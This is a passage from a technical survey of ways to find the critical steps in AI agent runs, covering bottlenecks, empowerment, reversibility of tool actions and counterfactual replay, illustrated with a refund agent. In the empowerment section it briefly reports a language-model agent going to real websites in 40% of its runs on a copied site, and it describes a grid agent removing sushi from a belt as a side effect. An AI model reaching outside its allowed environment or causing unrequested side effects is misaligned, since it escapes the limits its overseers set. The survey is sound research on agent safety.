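In larger rooms, the states beside the door can score higher than the door, because they also lie on routes within their own room. If each room is a three-by-three grid and the door joins the middles of the facing sides, the door scores 81 and the states next to it score 85 each. Şimşek and Barto saw the same pattern in their two-room example. A tester should therefore treat a door and its neighbours as one place.

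Betweenness also finds important states that minimum cuts miss. In noughts and crosses, Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to routes that ended in a win and 0 to all others. The highest-scoring board offered the player two ways to set up a fork, where the player threatens to win in two places at once. No small cut separates such boards from the rest of the game.

In tests in several small environments, agents with ready-made skills for reaching high-betweenness states learned much faster than agents with only single actions. Skills for reaching randomly chosen states helped far less, so the benefit came mostly from which states the skills led to.

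### Branching points

*InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) objects that bottlenecks can be far too common. In a T-shaped maze, the agent starts at the bottom and the goal is at one end of the top bar. The paper argues that every state in this maze is a bottleneck, but that only the junction calls for a decision.

They define a decision state as one where the agent's action depends on its goal. The measure is the information that the action A carries about the goal G in state S:

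I(A; G | S) = E[ D_KL( π(a|s,g) ‖ π₀(a|s) ) ]

Here π(a|s,g) is the policy for goal g, π₀ is the default policy, which averages π over goals, and D_KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. In the corridor, the agent moves forward whatever its goal, so D_KL is zero. At the junction, it turns left for one goal and right for the other. If the goals are equally likely, the default policy there is 50/50 and D_KL is one bit.

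Goyal and colleagues penalised agents during training for using information about the goal. This encouraged the agents to follow habits except where the goal mattered. Agents trained on two-room mazes solved mazes of ten small rooms almost perfectly, while agents trained without the penalty solved fewer than half.

The junction would also have a large value spread once the goal is known, since one turn is right and the other wrong. The formula finds the junction without estimating those values, but it requires a policy trained on many goals. The formula is also hard to apply to language models, because almost every tool call contains details of the task. The refund agent's first search includes the customer's email address, so comparing the exact text would make every step look like a decision. Comparing only which tool the agent calls would be more informative. In a shop that handles both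 refunds and exchanges, the agent might always begin with a customer search and choose different tools only later.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures an agent's influence over its future states. The original definition takes the largest influence the agent could have with any way of choosing its actions. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure the influence it has under its actual policy:

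I(a; s\* | s) = E[ log ( P(s\* | s,a) / P(s\* | s) ) ]

The future state s\* is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. The formula doesn't include a goal or reward. Empowerment is two bits if four equally likely actions lead to four different futures, and zero if all four lead to the same future.

Their method, EELMA, converts text into lists of numbers and trains networks to match each moment with its future, once with the action included and once without. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the action affects what follows. In two small games where the researchers could compute the true value, the estimates' rank correlations with it ranged from 0.80 to 0.94.

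One of their experiments comes close to detecting a bottleneck in a realistic task. They changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones −0.094, although neither the method nor the benchmark rewarded logging in. The difference was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames, which makes sense because a valid username gives no access until the right password follows. Average influence cannot really be negative, so these scores are better for ranking steps than for measuring their exact influence.

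An action can score high without mattering to the task. In customer-service tasks for a retailer, where all three models tested failed almost every time, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented many kinds of invalid tool call, each with its own error message. On a copy of Reddit, one model went to real websites in 40% of its runs, which also inflated its score. Empowerment can identify a login that opens up new options, or an action after which options are lost, but someone still has to check whether the task needs those options.

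### Making a map from text

Every method so far assumes that the agent returns to states it has visited before. A language model's history grows at every step and almost never repeats word for word. If each history counts as a separate state, two runs share no states after they first differ, so there are no later bottlenecks that both pass through.

Developers therefore have to group histories. *Back to the Definition* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, merges states with identical descriptions when the environment provides them. Otherwise, it converts the text into lists of numbers and merges histories whose lists are similar enough. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) merges states with very similar neighbours on the map. A developer could also group histories by web page, database contents or completed subgoal.

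Song and colleagues described the same positions in a grid game in different words. A method that counted each wording as a new state, instead of grouping wordings of the same position, had a typical error of 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 bits for EELMA.

Grouping too freely causes the opposite problem. The refund agent's history just before the payment looks much like its history just after, but merging the two would hide the payment. Grouping by database contents would separate them, but it would also merge an agent that has noticed its mistake with one that hasn't.

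Bottlenecks also become harder to detect as the state includes more things that change. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) applied an earlier graph method by Şimşek and colleagues to a map with a single bottleneck. The method found the bottleneck easily with one agent and less clearly with two, and missed it with three or more. Each state in this experiment included every agent's position, so the same bottleneck corresponded to many different states. A shop database that changes while the agent works could make bottlenecks hard to detect in a similar way.

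*MileGPO* (2026) brings the comparison of successful and failed runs to language-model agents. It collects several runs of the same task, merges their states and scores each non-final state that a successful run visited. The score combines three numbers:

- how far the success rate of runs through the state exceeds the average
- the share of successful runs that visit it
- its number of links on the map, relative to the best-connected of these states

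It also looks for traps, which are states that appear only in failed runs and either recur across several failures or are revisited. The number of links is a weak substitute for betweenness. In the two-room example, the door has two links, the same as A and fewer than C, which has three.

### Subgoals and chains of evidence

Researchers can also have a language model read the task or a finished run and mark the important points, instead of drawing a map. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide web tasks into subgoals. Only 60% of successful runs completed all their subgoals, whereas every successful run would have done so if the subgoals were true bottlenecks. Some agents found another way. Gemini also judged whether the agent had completed each subgoal, so a few of the apparent detours may be grading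 errors.

The subgoals were still a good measure of progress. When a successful run and a failed run are picked at random, the successful one has completed the larger share of its subgoals about 84% of the time, counting ties as half.

Wang and colleagues look for the key decision step in a failed run by comparing the run with successful ones and marking the first clear divergence. For example, one agent had to find out where *The Chair* was filmed in Pennsylvania. At its third step it opened the page of a 2007 film with the same title, and it never recovered. If an agent gets stuck in a loop, the method marks the step where the loop began. Their analyser matched human labels on 37 of 40 runs, but those labels gave the type of failure, not the step. A divergence may also be harmless if the agent's different route would have worked.

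Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, use a stricter definition, under which an action in a successful run is critical if removing it would prevent success. In practice, their labels came from different rules in different environments:

| Environment | How Jiang and colleagues chose critical actions |
|---|---|
| Maze | Moves that bring the agent closer to the goal or out of a dead end |
| Household tasks | Selection by a language model |
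| Science experiments | Human labels, then a consistency check by a language model |
| Weather and film databases | Tool calls that return a valid response |

The last rule is much looser than the definition, since a valid weather query may repeat an earlier one. The labels were still useful for training. A one-billion-parameter model trained on every action in successful runs completed 48.5% of household tasks. When it was trained only on the critical actions, which made up fewer than half of the examples, it completed 80.5%. This shows that the other actions were poor examples to copy, but it doesn't show that a fault in one of them would be harmless.

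*CRISP* (Mo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest chain of evidence behind an answer found by searching the web. A large language model works backwards from the final answer, judging one step at a time. It marks a step that supplies necessary evidence or leads directly to it, unless a later marked step already supplies the same evidence more directly or completely.

Mo and colleagues checked these labels more thoroughly than the others. On questions with known evidence documents, 98% of the marked steps contained at least one of those documents. The marked steps covered all the evidence in 80% of runs, compared with 73% when the same model labelled each run in a single pass. This check included only runs with correct answers.

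In another experiment on 100 questions, they removed the final answer and let the agent continue from part of its history. It answered 35% correctly with the full history, 33% with only the marked steps and 27% with only the unmarked ones. This is the expected order, but the six-question difference between marked and unmarked steps could easily be chance, and the agent could search again for whatever was missing.

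Even accurate evidence labels can be misleading about where a fault would do damage. If two steps find the same document, the procedure usually marks only the later one, but a fault there may do no damage because the agent has already read the document. The procedure also never marks a step that only rules out a wrong answer, even though a false result at that step could make the agent accept that answer.

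All these labels describe finished runs, whereas a tester who injects faults during a run has to choose before the tool responds. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, trained a model to classify each proposed action in advance as critical, exploratory or noisy. An exploratory action reduces uncertainty, and a noisy one is repetitive, irrelevant or misguided. On 3,000 decisions from search, command-line and software-engineering tasks, the model scored 70.5% on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the three classes, compared with 59.9% for the best general-purpose model. Models produced the labels through repeated annotation and review, so the score measures agreement with those judgements, not whether changing the action would have changed the result.

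### Wrong choices and blocked steps

A step's place in the task can make it critical in two senses. A wrong choice there may send the run in a bad direction, or a fault that blocks the step may leave the agent unable to continue. In the corridor of the T-shaped maze, the only sensible action is to move forward, and a wrong move does little harm because the agent can turn back. But a wall across the corridor makes both goals unreachable.

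The refund task shows the same difference. The two search methods at step A are equally good, so the agent can't choose badly between them. But if the customer database stays down, neither method works and the chance of success falls from 0.80 to zero. If only one method fails and the agent switches to the other, the chance remains 0.80. Every successful refund passes through all four steps, so calling them all bottlenecks doesn't help a tester choose among them. The steps differ in whether the agent has another way to get the same thing done.

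Betweenness can miss that distinction because it counts only the shortest routes. Suppose a back passage with two states also connects C to E in the two-room example. The door's score is still 9, since the shortest routes between the rooms still use it, but closing the door now adds only one step. The minimum cut between the rooms rises from one link to two, because blocking a single link no longer separates them. The cut is therefore the better guide for faults that block a tool. The message-loss experiments by Zhou and colleagues fit this account, since the one workflow design that usually survived a late loss had another path for the evidence.

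The two senses call for different faults. If a step has no alternative, blocking it permanently makes every agent fail, so the success rate can't separate good agents from bad ones, though a tester can still see which agents report the failure honestly. A short outage tests whether the agent tries again, and blocking one of several routes tests whether it finds another. At a branching point, a misleading result reveals more than an outage. If the shop's order list returned the wrong dates at step B, the refund agent could continue without an error message and refund the wrong order.

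## Third view: a step is critical when it cannot be undone

If the refund agent chooses the wrong order and notices before it pays, it can go back and choose again in a few extra steps. If it notices only after the payment, it may have no way to recover the money, and then the run fails whatever it does next. The argument for treating irreversible steps as the critical ones is that a mistake in one permanently determines part of the result.

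The idea is attractive in practice because developers can often tell from a tool's description whether its effects are permanent, without value estimates or a map of the task. Timing also matters. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue in *Designing for Doubt* (2026) that an irreversible action early in a run limits the corrections available afterwards, so its harm includes everything that follows from it.

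### Getting back to the start

The formal work began with robots and other machines that learn by trying unfamiliar actions and may break in the process. Many learning algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) write in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that in such an environment "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The assumption fails for a helicopter learning to fly, because it can't recover from a crash.

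Moldovan and Abbeel therefore define safety as the ability to return. Suppose somebody recalls the agent at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. The agent's exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r for which

E[ P(the agent reaches s₀ from S_T by following π_r) ] ≥ δ

Here s₀ is the home state. The expectation covers both where the agent might be when the recall comes and what it doesn't know about its environment. With δ = 0.99, the helicopter would land safely after at least 99% of recalls.

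Two of their examples show why labelling individual steps can mislead. In one, two plans begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One plan is safe at a level of 0.8, but the other repeats a different action until the agent is certain to be trapped. Neither the shared action nor the shared state is safe or unsafe in itself, because the danger depends on what the agent does next and how often. Similarly, a shop agent that wrongly gives one customer a small goodwill credit does little harm, but repeating the mistake a thousand times could be expensive.

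In the other example, the agent knows that one of two routes leads back but not which one, so Moldovan and Abbeel regard the outward step as unsafe. For the same reason, a backup is of little use to a language-model agent that doesn't know where the backup is or how to restore it.

The ability to return isn't enough for safety either. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause simulated a rover exploring the ground around a crater. When their method didn't check whether the rover could return, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. When the method checked for return but ignored danger, it treated every location as reachable. With both checks, it explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach. Likewise, an office agent might make a private folder public for an hour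 and then restore the old setting, but people may have copied the files in the meantime.

### How much a step rules out

Asking only whether the agent can return gives a yes-or-no answer. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, object that this treats breaking one vase like breaking a hundred. They start from the reachability of a state y from a state x:

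R(x; y) = max E[ γ^N ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and the maximum is over all policies. The discount γ makes distant states count for less. With γ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y from x that any policy can achieve.

Relative reachability compares the current state s_t with a baseline state s′_t, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

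d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0 )

The sum runs over all states s, and |S| is their number. The result is the average reachability the agent has lost. States that have become easier to reach don't offset the losses.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out again. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could later push it back. Pushing it back would leave the agent on the other side of the box, so the agent can't restore the exact starting state on either route. A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline was therefore the same for both routes, and agents trained with it took the shorter one. Agents trained with relative reachability took the longer route, because a box in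 the corner makes many more states unreachable.

The choice of baseline, the state that the current state is compared with, also matters. In another grid, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents trained with relative reachability took the sushi off the belt, since eating it is irreversible. They stopped interfering when the baseline was what would have happened without the agent. Customers and staff likewise change a shop's database while the agent works, so a fair measure should count only the changes that the agent causes.

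Because the measure weights all states equally, it counts every outcome the agent has ruled out, whether or not anybody wanted it. Suppose the refund task has only three states: unpaid, right amount paid and wrong amount paid. From the unpaid state, the agent can reach all three. After either payment, it can reach only the state it is in. With γ = 1 and "unpaid" as the baseline, the right payment and the wrong one therefore both score 2/3.

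Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them. If "right amount paid" has a weight of 1 and the other two states have a weight of 0, the right payment scores 0 and the wrong one scores 1. This gives the answer a tester wants, but somebody has to supply the weights. The exact calculation is also impractical outside small grids, because it compares all pairs of states.

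### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Applying Moldovan and Abbeel's definition requires at least the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and Krakovna and colleagues used a simulator to work out what would have happened without the agent. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* points out that judging reversibility requires a working knowledge of the environment's physics, which a standard reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues estimate reversibility from recorded runs instead.

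The method trains a network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. If the agent moves freely between two rooms, either room may come first, so the network's predictions are no better than chance. An intact vase always comes before the broken one, so the network learns to give that order a probability close to 1. An action that leads from x to y looks irreversible if the network gives a high probability that x comes before y. Nobody has to label any action, because the recording already contains the correct order.

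Grinsztajn and colleagues use the score in two methods. One discourages the agent from exploring transitions that look irreversible, and the other blocks actions whose score passes a threshold. In simple artificial tasks, their agents learned to avoid failure completely and caused no side effects, even without access to the reward. The researchers also applied the approach to Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

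If the agent ever goes from y back to x, a return is possible, but if it never does, the return may be impossible or the agent may never have tried. This is a serious weakness of using order as evidence when agents follow a routine. The refund agent, for example, always finds the customer before it writes the email, so a network trained on its runs would learn a fixed order even if nothing prevents the agent from searching again.

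*Learning to Undo* (2025), by Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, identifies two more problems. The method considers only observations within a fixed time window, so it can miss a return that takes longer. It also uses a single threshold for the whole environment, and developers have to retune it for each new environment. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, add the case of an object that has fallen off a table and out of a robot's reach. Successive observations of it are identical, so their order carries no information, and the network can't distinguish an object that is lost for good from one that is safely at rest.

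### The same fall with and without a tray

Shaik and Venkataraman test whether a state is irreversible by using simulators that can save and restore an exact state. Their program saves the state, tries out ways of recovering from it, and then restores the saved state. It labels a state irreversible only if every attempt fails.

They also built pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the agent can recover from a mistake. In one pair, a robot arm moves objects on a table. The arm gets no outside help, so an object that falls on the floor stays there. As the researchers moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object lost rose from 10% to 95%. When there was a tray just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects fell off the table just as often, but no run ended with the object lost.

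The result is zero largely because the measure counts only irrecoverable endings and the tray makes every fall recoverable. The design is still useful because it separates making a mistake from being unable to undo it. A tester could do the same for an agent that uses tools by forcing the same wrong deletion with and without a working backup. The difference in final success rate would show how much of the damage came from being unable to undo the deletion.

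Small risks also add up when nobody resets the environment. If each step has a 1% chance of an irreversible mistake, the agent has about a 67% chance of getting through 40 steps without one, but only about a 2% chance of getting through 400. An agent that works on a live customer database faces this growing risk even if each task is short, because damage from one task remains when the next begins.

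Detecting danger doesn't always help. A monitor trained to predict falls ranked dangerous states above safe ones about 98% of the time. But in the hardest version of one table task, the arm lost the object in 95% of runs, whether or not a safety system could override its actions. Even an override that used the simulator's correct labels made no difference. The object started near the edge and was already sliding outwards, and the arm couldn't reach around to block it.

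The critical step can therefore come before the irreversible event, at the last moment when the agent could still prevent it. If a shop's software automatically sends approved refunds overnight, the agent's last chance to correct one comes before the software runs. The agent does nothing when the money leaves.

### Dead ends in a box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The player may not notice the mistake until several moves later. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) uses the game to study whether a model can learn to look ahead where it matters. The model, Agima, generates pictures of the likely results of its moves before making them. The paper calls a state critical if at least one alternative action would make the puzzle unsolvable.

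The researchers first trained one version of Agima on annotated expert solutions. A program looked for positions where the expert's push kept the puzzle solvable but another legal push would jam a box against a wall. It inserted the bad push, a picture of the result and a decision to reject that push at up to three of these positions per puzzle. About 27% of the two-box training puzzles had no such position. Critical states are probably more common than this figure suggests, because the program recognised only dead ends against walls.

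They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on three-box puzzles, rewarding it only for solving the whole puzzle. On 400 harder test puzzles, success rose from 30.0% to 50.3%. The model examined only slightly more alternatives per puzzle (an average of 1.89, up from 1.70), but a larger share of them were at critical states. The total number of moves it imagined fell from 23.6 to 21.6, so it didn't improve by looking ahead more.

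Nobody told the model where to examine alternatives during this second stage, so the shift suggests that checking irreversible choices helps. But the annotated examples had already taught the model to check at such points, and the researchers didn't compare it with a model that put the same effort into other steps. Another version, which compares complete plans, also improved, from 30.3% to 41.0%, so better-placed checks may explain only part of the gain.

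The definition depends on whether the puzzle can still be solved, not on whether the player can reverse the push. Pushing a box onto a marked square in a corner is also permanent, but it may be the right move. In Sokoban, an unsolvable position always means failure, so the definition combines irreversibility with the loss it causes, whereas labels for tools usually describe only irreversibility.

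### Four classes of tool action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) considers what happens when a user changes a request while the agent is working on it. The paper sorts tool actions by what the agent would have to do if an action it had already taken conflicted with the new request.

| Class | Effect on the outside world | Example | Cost if the action conflicts with the new request |
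|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | No change | Query a database | None |
| Reversible | The agent can undo it exactly | Create a file | Usually small, such as deleting the file |
| Compensable | The agent can't undo it exactly but can make the result acceptable | Book a ticket | Unavoidable, such as a cancellation fee |
| Irreversible | No affordable remedy exists | Make a payment that then settles | The agent can't fully satisfy the new request |

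The name of the first class is slightly confusing, because programmers normally call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, even if doing it the first time changes something.

The last column is what Zhai and colleagues call the irreversibility cost principle. A better model or planner can help avoid these costs by not taking the wrong action, but it can't remove them once the agent has acted, because they depend on the tools. Developers can reduce them by adding a cancellation function, making actions reversible by default or moving irreversible steps towards the end of the task.

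Their reversibility ratio summarises a whole set of tools:

ρ = (number of idempotent and reversible tools) / (number of available tools)

The refund agent has four tools. Customer search and order lookup change nothing, email is compensable, and payment is irreversible, so the agent's ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. Zhai and colleagues infer that an agent with a lower ratio will take more actions with unavoidable costs during a run, but this holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. Adding six more search tools would raise the refund agent's ratio to 0.8 without making the payment any safer.

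Tests of the principle used simulated tasks such as planning an event or arranging travel. The user normally changed the request just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, and a separate copy of the agent's language model scored the final result from 1 to 5. When every tool was idempotent or reversible, an agent that undid its work and started again scored 3.93 on average, about the same as an agent that knew the final request from the start (3.89). When only a quarter of the tools were idempotent or reversible, the restarting agent scored 2.67 and the fully informed one 3.36.

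The difference between the two agents grows, as the principle predicts. But Zhai and colleagues attribute part of the restarting agent's decline to the step limit, which sometimes ended a run before the agent had finished its second attempt. Some of the loss therefore came from running out of steps, not from permanent effects.

### Why the class depends on the surroundings

Whether a tool call can be undone depends on the circumstances, so the tool's name isn't enough to classify it. Zhai and colleagues give the deletion of unique data without a backup as an example of an irreversible action, but the same command is reversible if the system takes a snapshot first. They class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, but neither a correction nor a snapshot of the sender's mailbox makes the customer forget an email they have already read. Timing also matters, since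 a shop may be able to cancel a payment that hasn't settled.

The class also depends on what the agent itself can undo. If only an administrator can restore the snapshot, the agent can't reverse the deletion, although the company can. Test environments make this distinction easy to miss because the tester can usually reset everything after a run, but an action may still be final for the agent during the run.

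A fault can also change whether a step is reversible. Suppose the backup tool returns "success" without saving anything, and the agent then deletes the original. The deletion can no longer be undone, even though the deletion tool worked correctly. A tester who looks only for tools with permanent effects would overlook the backup tool, but a fault there shows whether the agent checks its safeguards before relying on them.

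### Irreversibility and stakes

Irreversibility limits how much the agent can repair, but it doesn't measure how much a wrong choice lowers the chance of success. In the refund task, the agent can't fully undo either the payment at step C or the email at step D. Paying the wrong amount lowers the chance of success from 0.96 to zero, while either wording of the email leaves it at 0.96. A tester who divided faults equally between the two steps would use half of them on a choice that doesn't affect success.

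An obvious remedy is to multiply irreversibility by stakes. In the table, irreversibility is 1 if the agent can't undo the choice and 0 if it can. Stakes are the value lost if a mistake goes uncorrected, assuming that refunding the wrong order makes the task fail.

| Step | Irreversibility | Stakes | Product | Range of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Find the customer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Choose the order | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 |
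| C. Pay | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| D. Confirm by email | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product correctly removes the email and keeps the payment. But it gives the choice of order a score of zero, although that is where the agent loses most of its tasks. The agent can reverse the choice at any time before it pays, but only if it notices the mistake. A wrong order has a value of 0.45 and a right one 0.95, which means that the agent catches the mistake about 47% of the time. In the other 53% of cases, it pays, which makes the mistake permanent.

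A better formula includes both noticing and repairing:

expected loss = stakes × (1 − P(notice) × P(repair, if noticed))

For the choice of order, the expected loss is 0.95 × (1 − 0.47 × 1), or about 0.50. For the payment, the chance of repair is zero, so the expected loss is the full 0.96. Both results match the range of values, because a value already includes whatever the agent would do to correct a mistake. Multiplying the range by irreversibility would therefore count the chance of repair twice.

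Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe how mistakes go unnoticed when an agent continues on an assumption it hasn't checked. For example, a web page may be out of date, or a tool may return no clear sign of success. Later steps then build on the assumption, so an unnoticed fault at a reversible step, such as wrong dates in the order list, can do more damage than an error message at an irreversible one.

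The formula still misses harm that the task's score doesn't include. The email in the example has no stakes because both wordings are acceptable and go to the right person. If the agent sent the customer's details to a stranger, the harm would be permanent, but a checker that looked only at the refund could still record a success. Krakovna and colleagues developed their measure for this kind of problem, in which the reward doesn't depend on the vase.

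Even a mistake that the agent notices and can reverse may make a run fail if little time is left. In one of Zhai and colleagues' event-planning runs, the restarting agent discarded nine steps taken before the change of request and reached the step limit without a finished plan.

A list of irreversible tools is still an easy place to start, whether or not language-model agents go wrong most often at writes and payments. A tester can drop the tools that can do little harm and work backwards from the rest. For the refund agent, the tester would trace back from the payment to the order lookup, where a wrong result does no permanent harm until the agent acts on it.

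## Fourth view: a step is critical when changing it changes the result

Calling a step critical means claiming that changing it would probably have changed how the run ended. Value estimates, a map of the task or a list of irreversible tools can suggest which steps are critical, but the direct test is to replay the run with the step changed. If the agent succeeds as often as before, that change didn't matter, however important the step looked.

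Reading the record of a finished run is a poor substitute for changing a step and rerunning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, observe that researchers commonly explain an agent's failure by asking a person or a language model to read the record and label what went wrong. Such a label can't show whether the problem caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They cite a study of failed runs that also found verification failures in many successful runs.

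### The loss from acting at random

Grushin and colleagues define the true criticality of a step as the reward an agent can expect to lose if random actions replace its own for n steps in a row, starting at step t:

c(t, n) = E_π[R] − E_π′[R]

R is the discounted reward from step t onwards, and π is the agent's usual policy. The policy π′ is the same except that it chooses uniformly at random for the n steps. They estimate the difference as follows:

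1. Run the agent to step t and save the state.
2. Let the agent continue as usual and record the reward.
3. Restore the saved state, replace the next n actions with random ones, let the agent continue and record the reward. Repeat this N times.
4. Subtract the average reward of the disturbed runs from the reward of the undisturbed run.

Sampling keeps the work manageable, because four possible actions per step give more than a million sequences of ten actions. If the environment behaves randomly, the undisturbed run also needs repeating. The method works only if the program can save the state or the environment is deterministic, in which case the program can repeat all the actions from the beginning.

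If the refund agent acts randomly at step B alone, it picks either order with equal probability. Its chance of success falls from 0.80 to 0.70, so the true criticality of step B is 0.10. At step C, the chance falls from 0.95 to 0.48, so the criticality is 0.47. Steps A and D score zero because the options at each step are equally good.

The figure for step B is lower than the 0.25 from Huang and colleagues' measure, which compares a random choice with the best one. True criticality compares a random choice with what the agent would do, and this agent chooses the wrong order 30% of the time. If it chose the wrong order 70% of the time, its chance of success would be 0.60. A random choice would then improve the result, so the true criticality would be −0.10. A low score can therefore mean either that little is at stake or that the agent chooses badly.

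With n = 2, the second random action falls on step B, so step A also scores 0.10 even though its own choice makes no difference. Larger values of n can reveal mistakes that do harm only in combination, but they make it harder to tell which step was responsible.

To save time, Grushin and colleagues stop each replay after h steps. If rewards follow the same pattern throughout, stopping early misses an expected share γ^h of the effect. With γ = 0.99, replays of 459 steps miss about 1%. When a task has γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, every replay has to run to completion. Even the shortened replays are too slow to use while an agent is working, so Grushin and colleagues also relate true criticality to proxy scores that are faster to compute.

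### Finding critical steps in games

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers in explainable reinforcement learning developed three related methods for finding the steps that decide an agent's final reward, and tested them on agents that play games or control simulated machines. The numerical results are now mainly of historical interest, but more recent work on language models uses some of the same ideas.

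*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict the final reward from a recording of a whole game. A neural network encodes each step, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process captures similarities between steps and between games. A linear formula then produces the prediction, and its weights indicate how important each step is. The method needs only recordings, but its weights therefore reflect correlations.

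Guo and colleagues checked the weights by intervention. They repeated a recorded game up to the longest unbroken stretch of highly weighted steps, forced random actions throughout the stretch and let the agent finish. Their fidelity score is

log(l/T) − log(|d|/d_max)

where l is the length of the stretch, T is the length of the game, d is the change in reward and d_max is the largest possible change. A stretch that covers 5% of the game and changes the reward by half the maximum scores about −2.3. Lower scores are better here, but the two later methods reverse the sign.

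They also forced random actions at 30 steps that were often critical in the agent's wins. The agent's win rate in Pong fell by 65.5 percentage points when EDGE was used to pick the steps, compared with 19.9 to 30.3 points for four other explanation methods. In two simulated-robot games, EDGE's lead over the next best method was only one or two points. Grushin and colleagues object that tests of this kind penalise a method for marking harmless steps as critical but not for missing critical ones.

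Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, made intervention part of the training. A second network, called the mask, decides at each step whether to keep the agent's action or replace it with a random one. The mask learns to minimise

| η(masked agent) − η(original agent) |

where η is the expected total reward. It also has to replace at least a set share of the actions, because otherwise it could reach a perfect score by replacing none. The critical steps are those at which the mask is most likely to keep the agent's action.

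Across ten games, the masked agent's reward differed from the original agent's by 5.17% on average. This partly answers Grushin and colleagues' objection, since a mask that missed many critical steps would usually change the reward. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the mask can miss important steps whose effects on the reward cancel out.

They then compared methods by forcing random actions at 10% of the steps, chosen by each method's ranking. The table shows how far the agent's win rate fell, in percentage points. The value gap, which is the value of the best action minus the average, is the kind of measure used in the first view. The table compares it with methods that try to explain the final reward.

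| Game | Value gap | EDGE | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 36.2 | 63.0 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 28.9 | 2.6 | 35.9 |
| Connect 4 | 22.6 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu | 25.2 | 0.3 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 72.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 |

StateMask did the most damage in every game, although its lead over EDGE in Connect 4 is within the variation between repetitions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that value networks give similar values to neighbouring states, which makes the steps hard to rank. EDGE's results depended heavily on the set-up. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, it lowered the win rate by 2.6 points in this comparison but by 35.1 points in Guo and colleagues' test.

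A year later, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked in *RICE* whether an agent also learns more by practising from critical states. They simplified the mask by assuming that a trained agent acts at least as well as a random one. The masked agent then couldn't earn more reward than the original, so the mask could maximise the masked agent's reward plus a small bonus for each replaced action. They then continued training agents that had stopped improving, starting some runs at a critical state and others at the normal start, and gave the agents extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

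In a driving task, the score rose from 10.3 to 17.0, but only to 11.7 when the restarts came from random states the agent had visited. In a network-defence task, it rose from −23.6 to −20.0, while random restarts lowered it to −25.9. The advantage over random restarts was small in the simulated-robot tasks. An earlier method that started every practice run from a critical state made the agent worse at both driving and network defence. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

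They also note that an agent may already act perfectly in a critical state, in which case it learns little by practising from there. The refund agent's payment is close to this case.

### Decisive errors in language-model runs

Random actions seldom make sense for a language-model agent, so researchers usually start from a failed run instead and ask which correction would have saved it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error in this way. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. Then

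Δ_t = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0, and Δ_t = 0 otherwise

t\* = min { t : Δ_t = 1 }

A run can contain several decisive errors, and t\* is the earliest. Correcting step t leaves the earlier steps as they were and changes the later ones "accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, the condition on later steps counts a mistake as decisive even if the agent later repaired it, because a run with that mistake corrected and no further mistakes would also succeed. In practice, the people who label the runs have to judge which mistakes caused the failure.

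Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The experts spent about 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They didn't carry out the corrections, so the labels are informed judgements about what would have happened. The best automated method in 2025 found the labelled step in 14.2% of cases.

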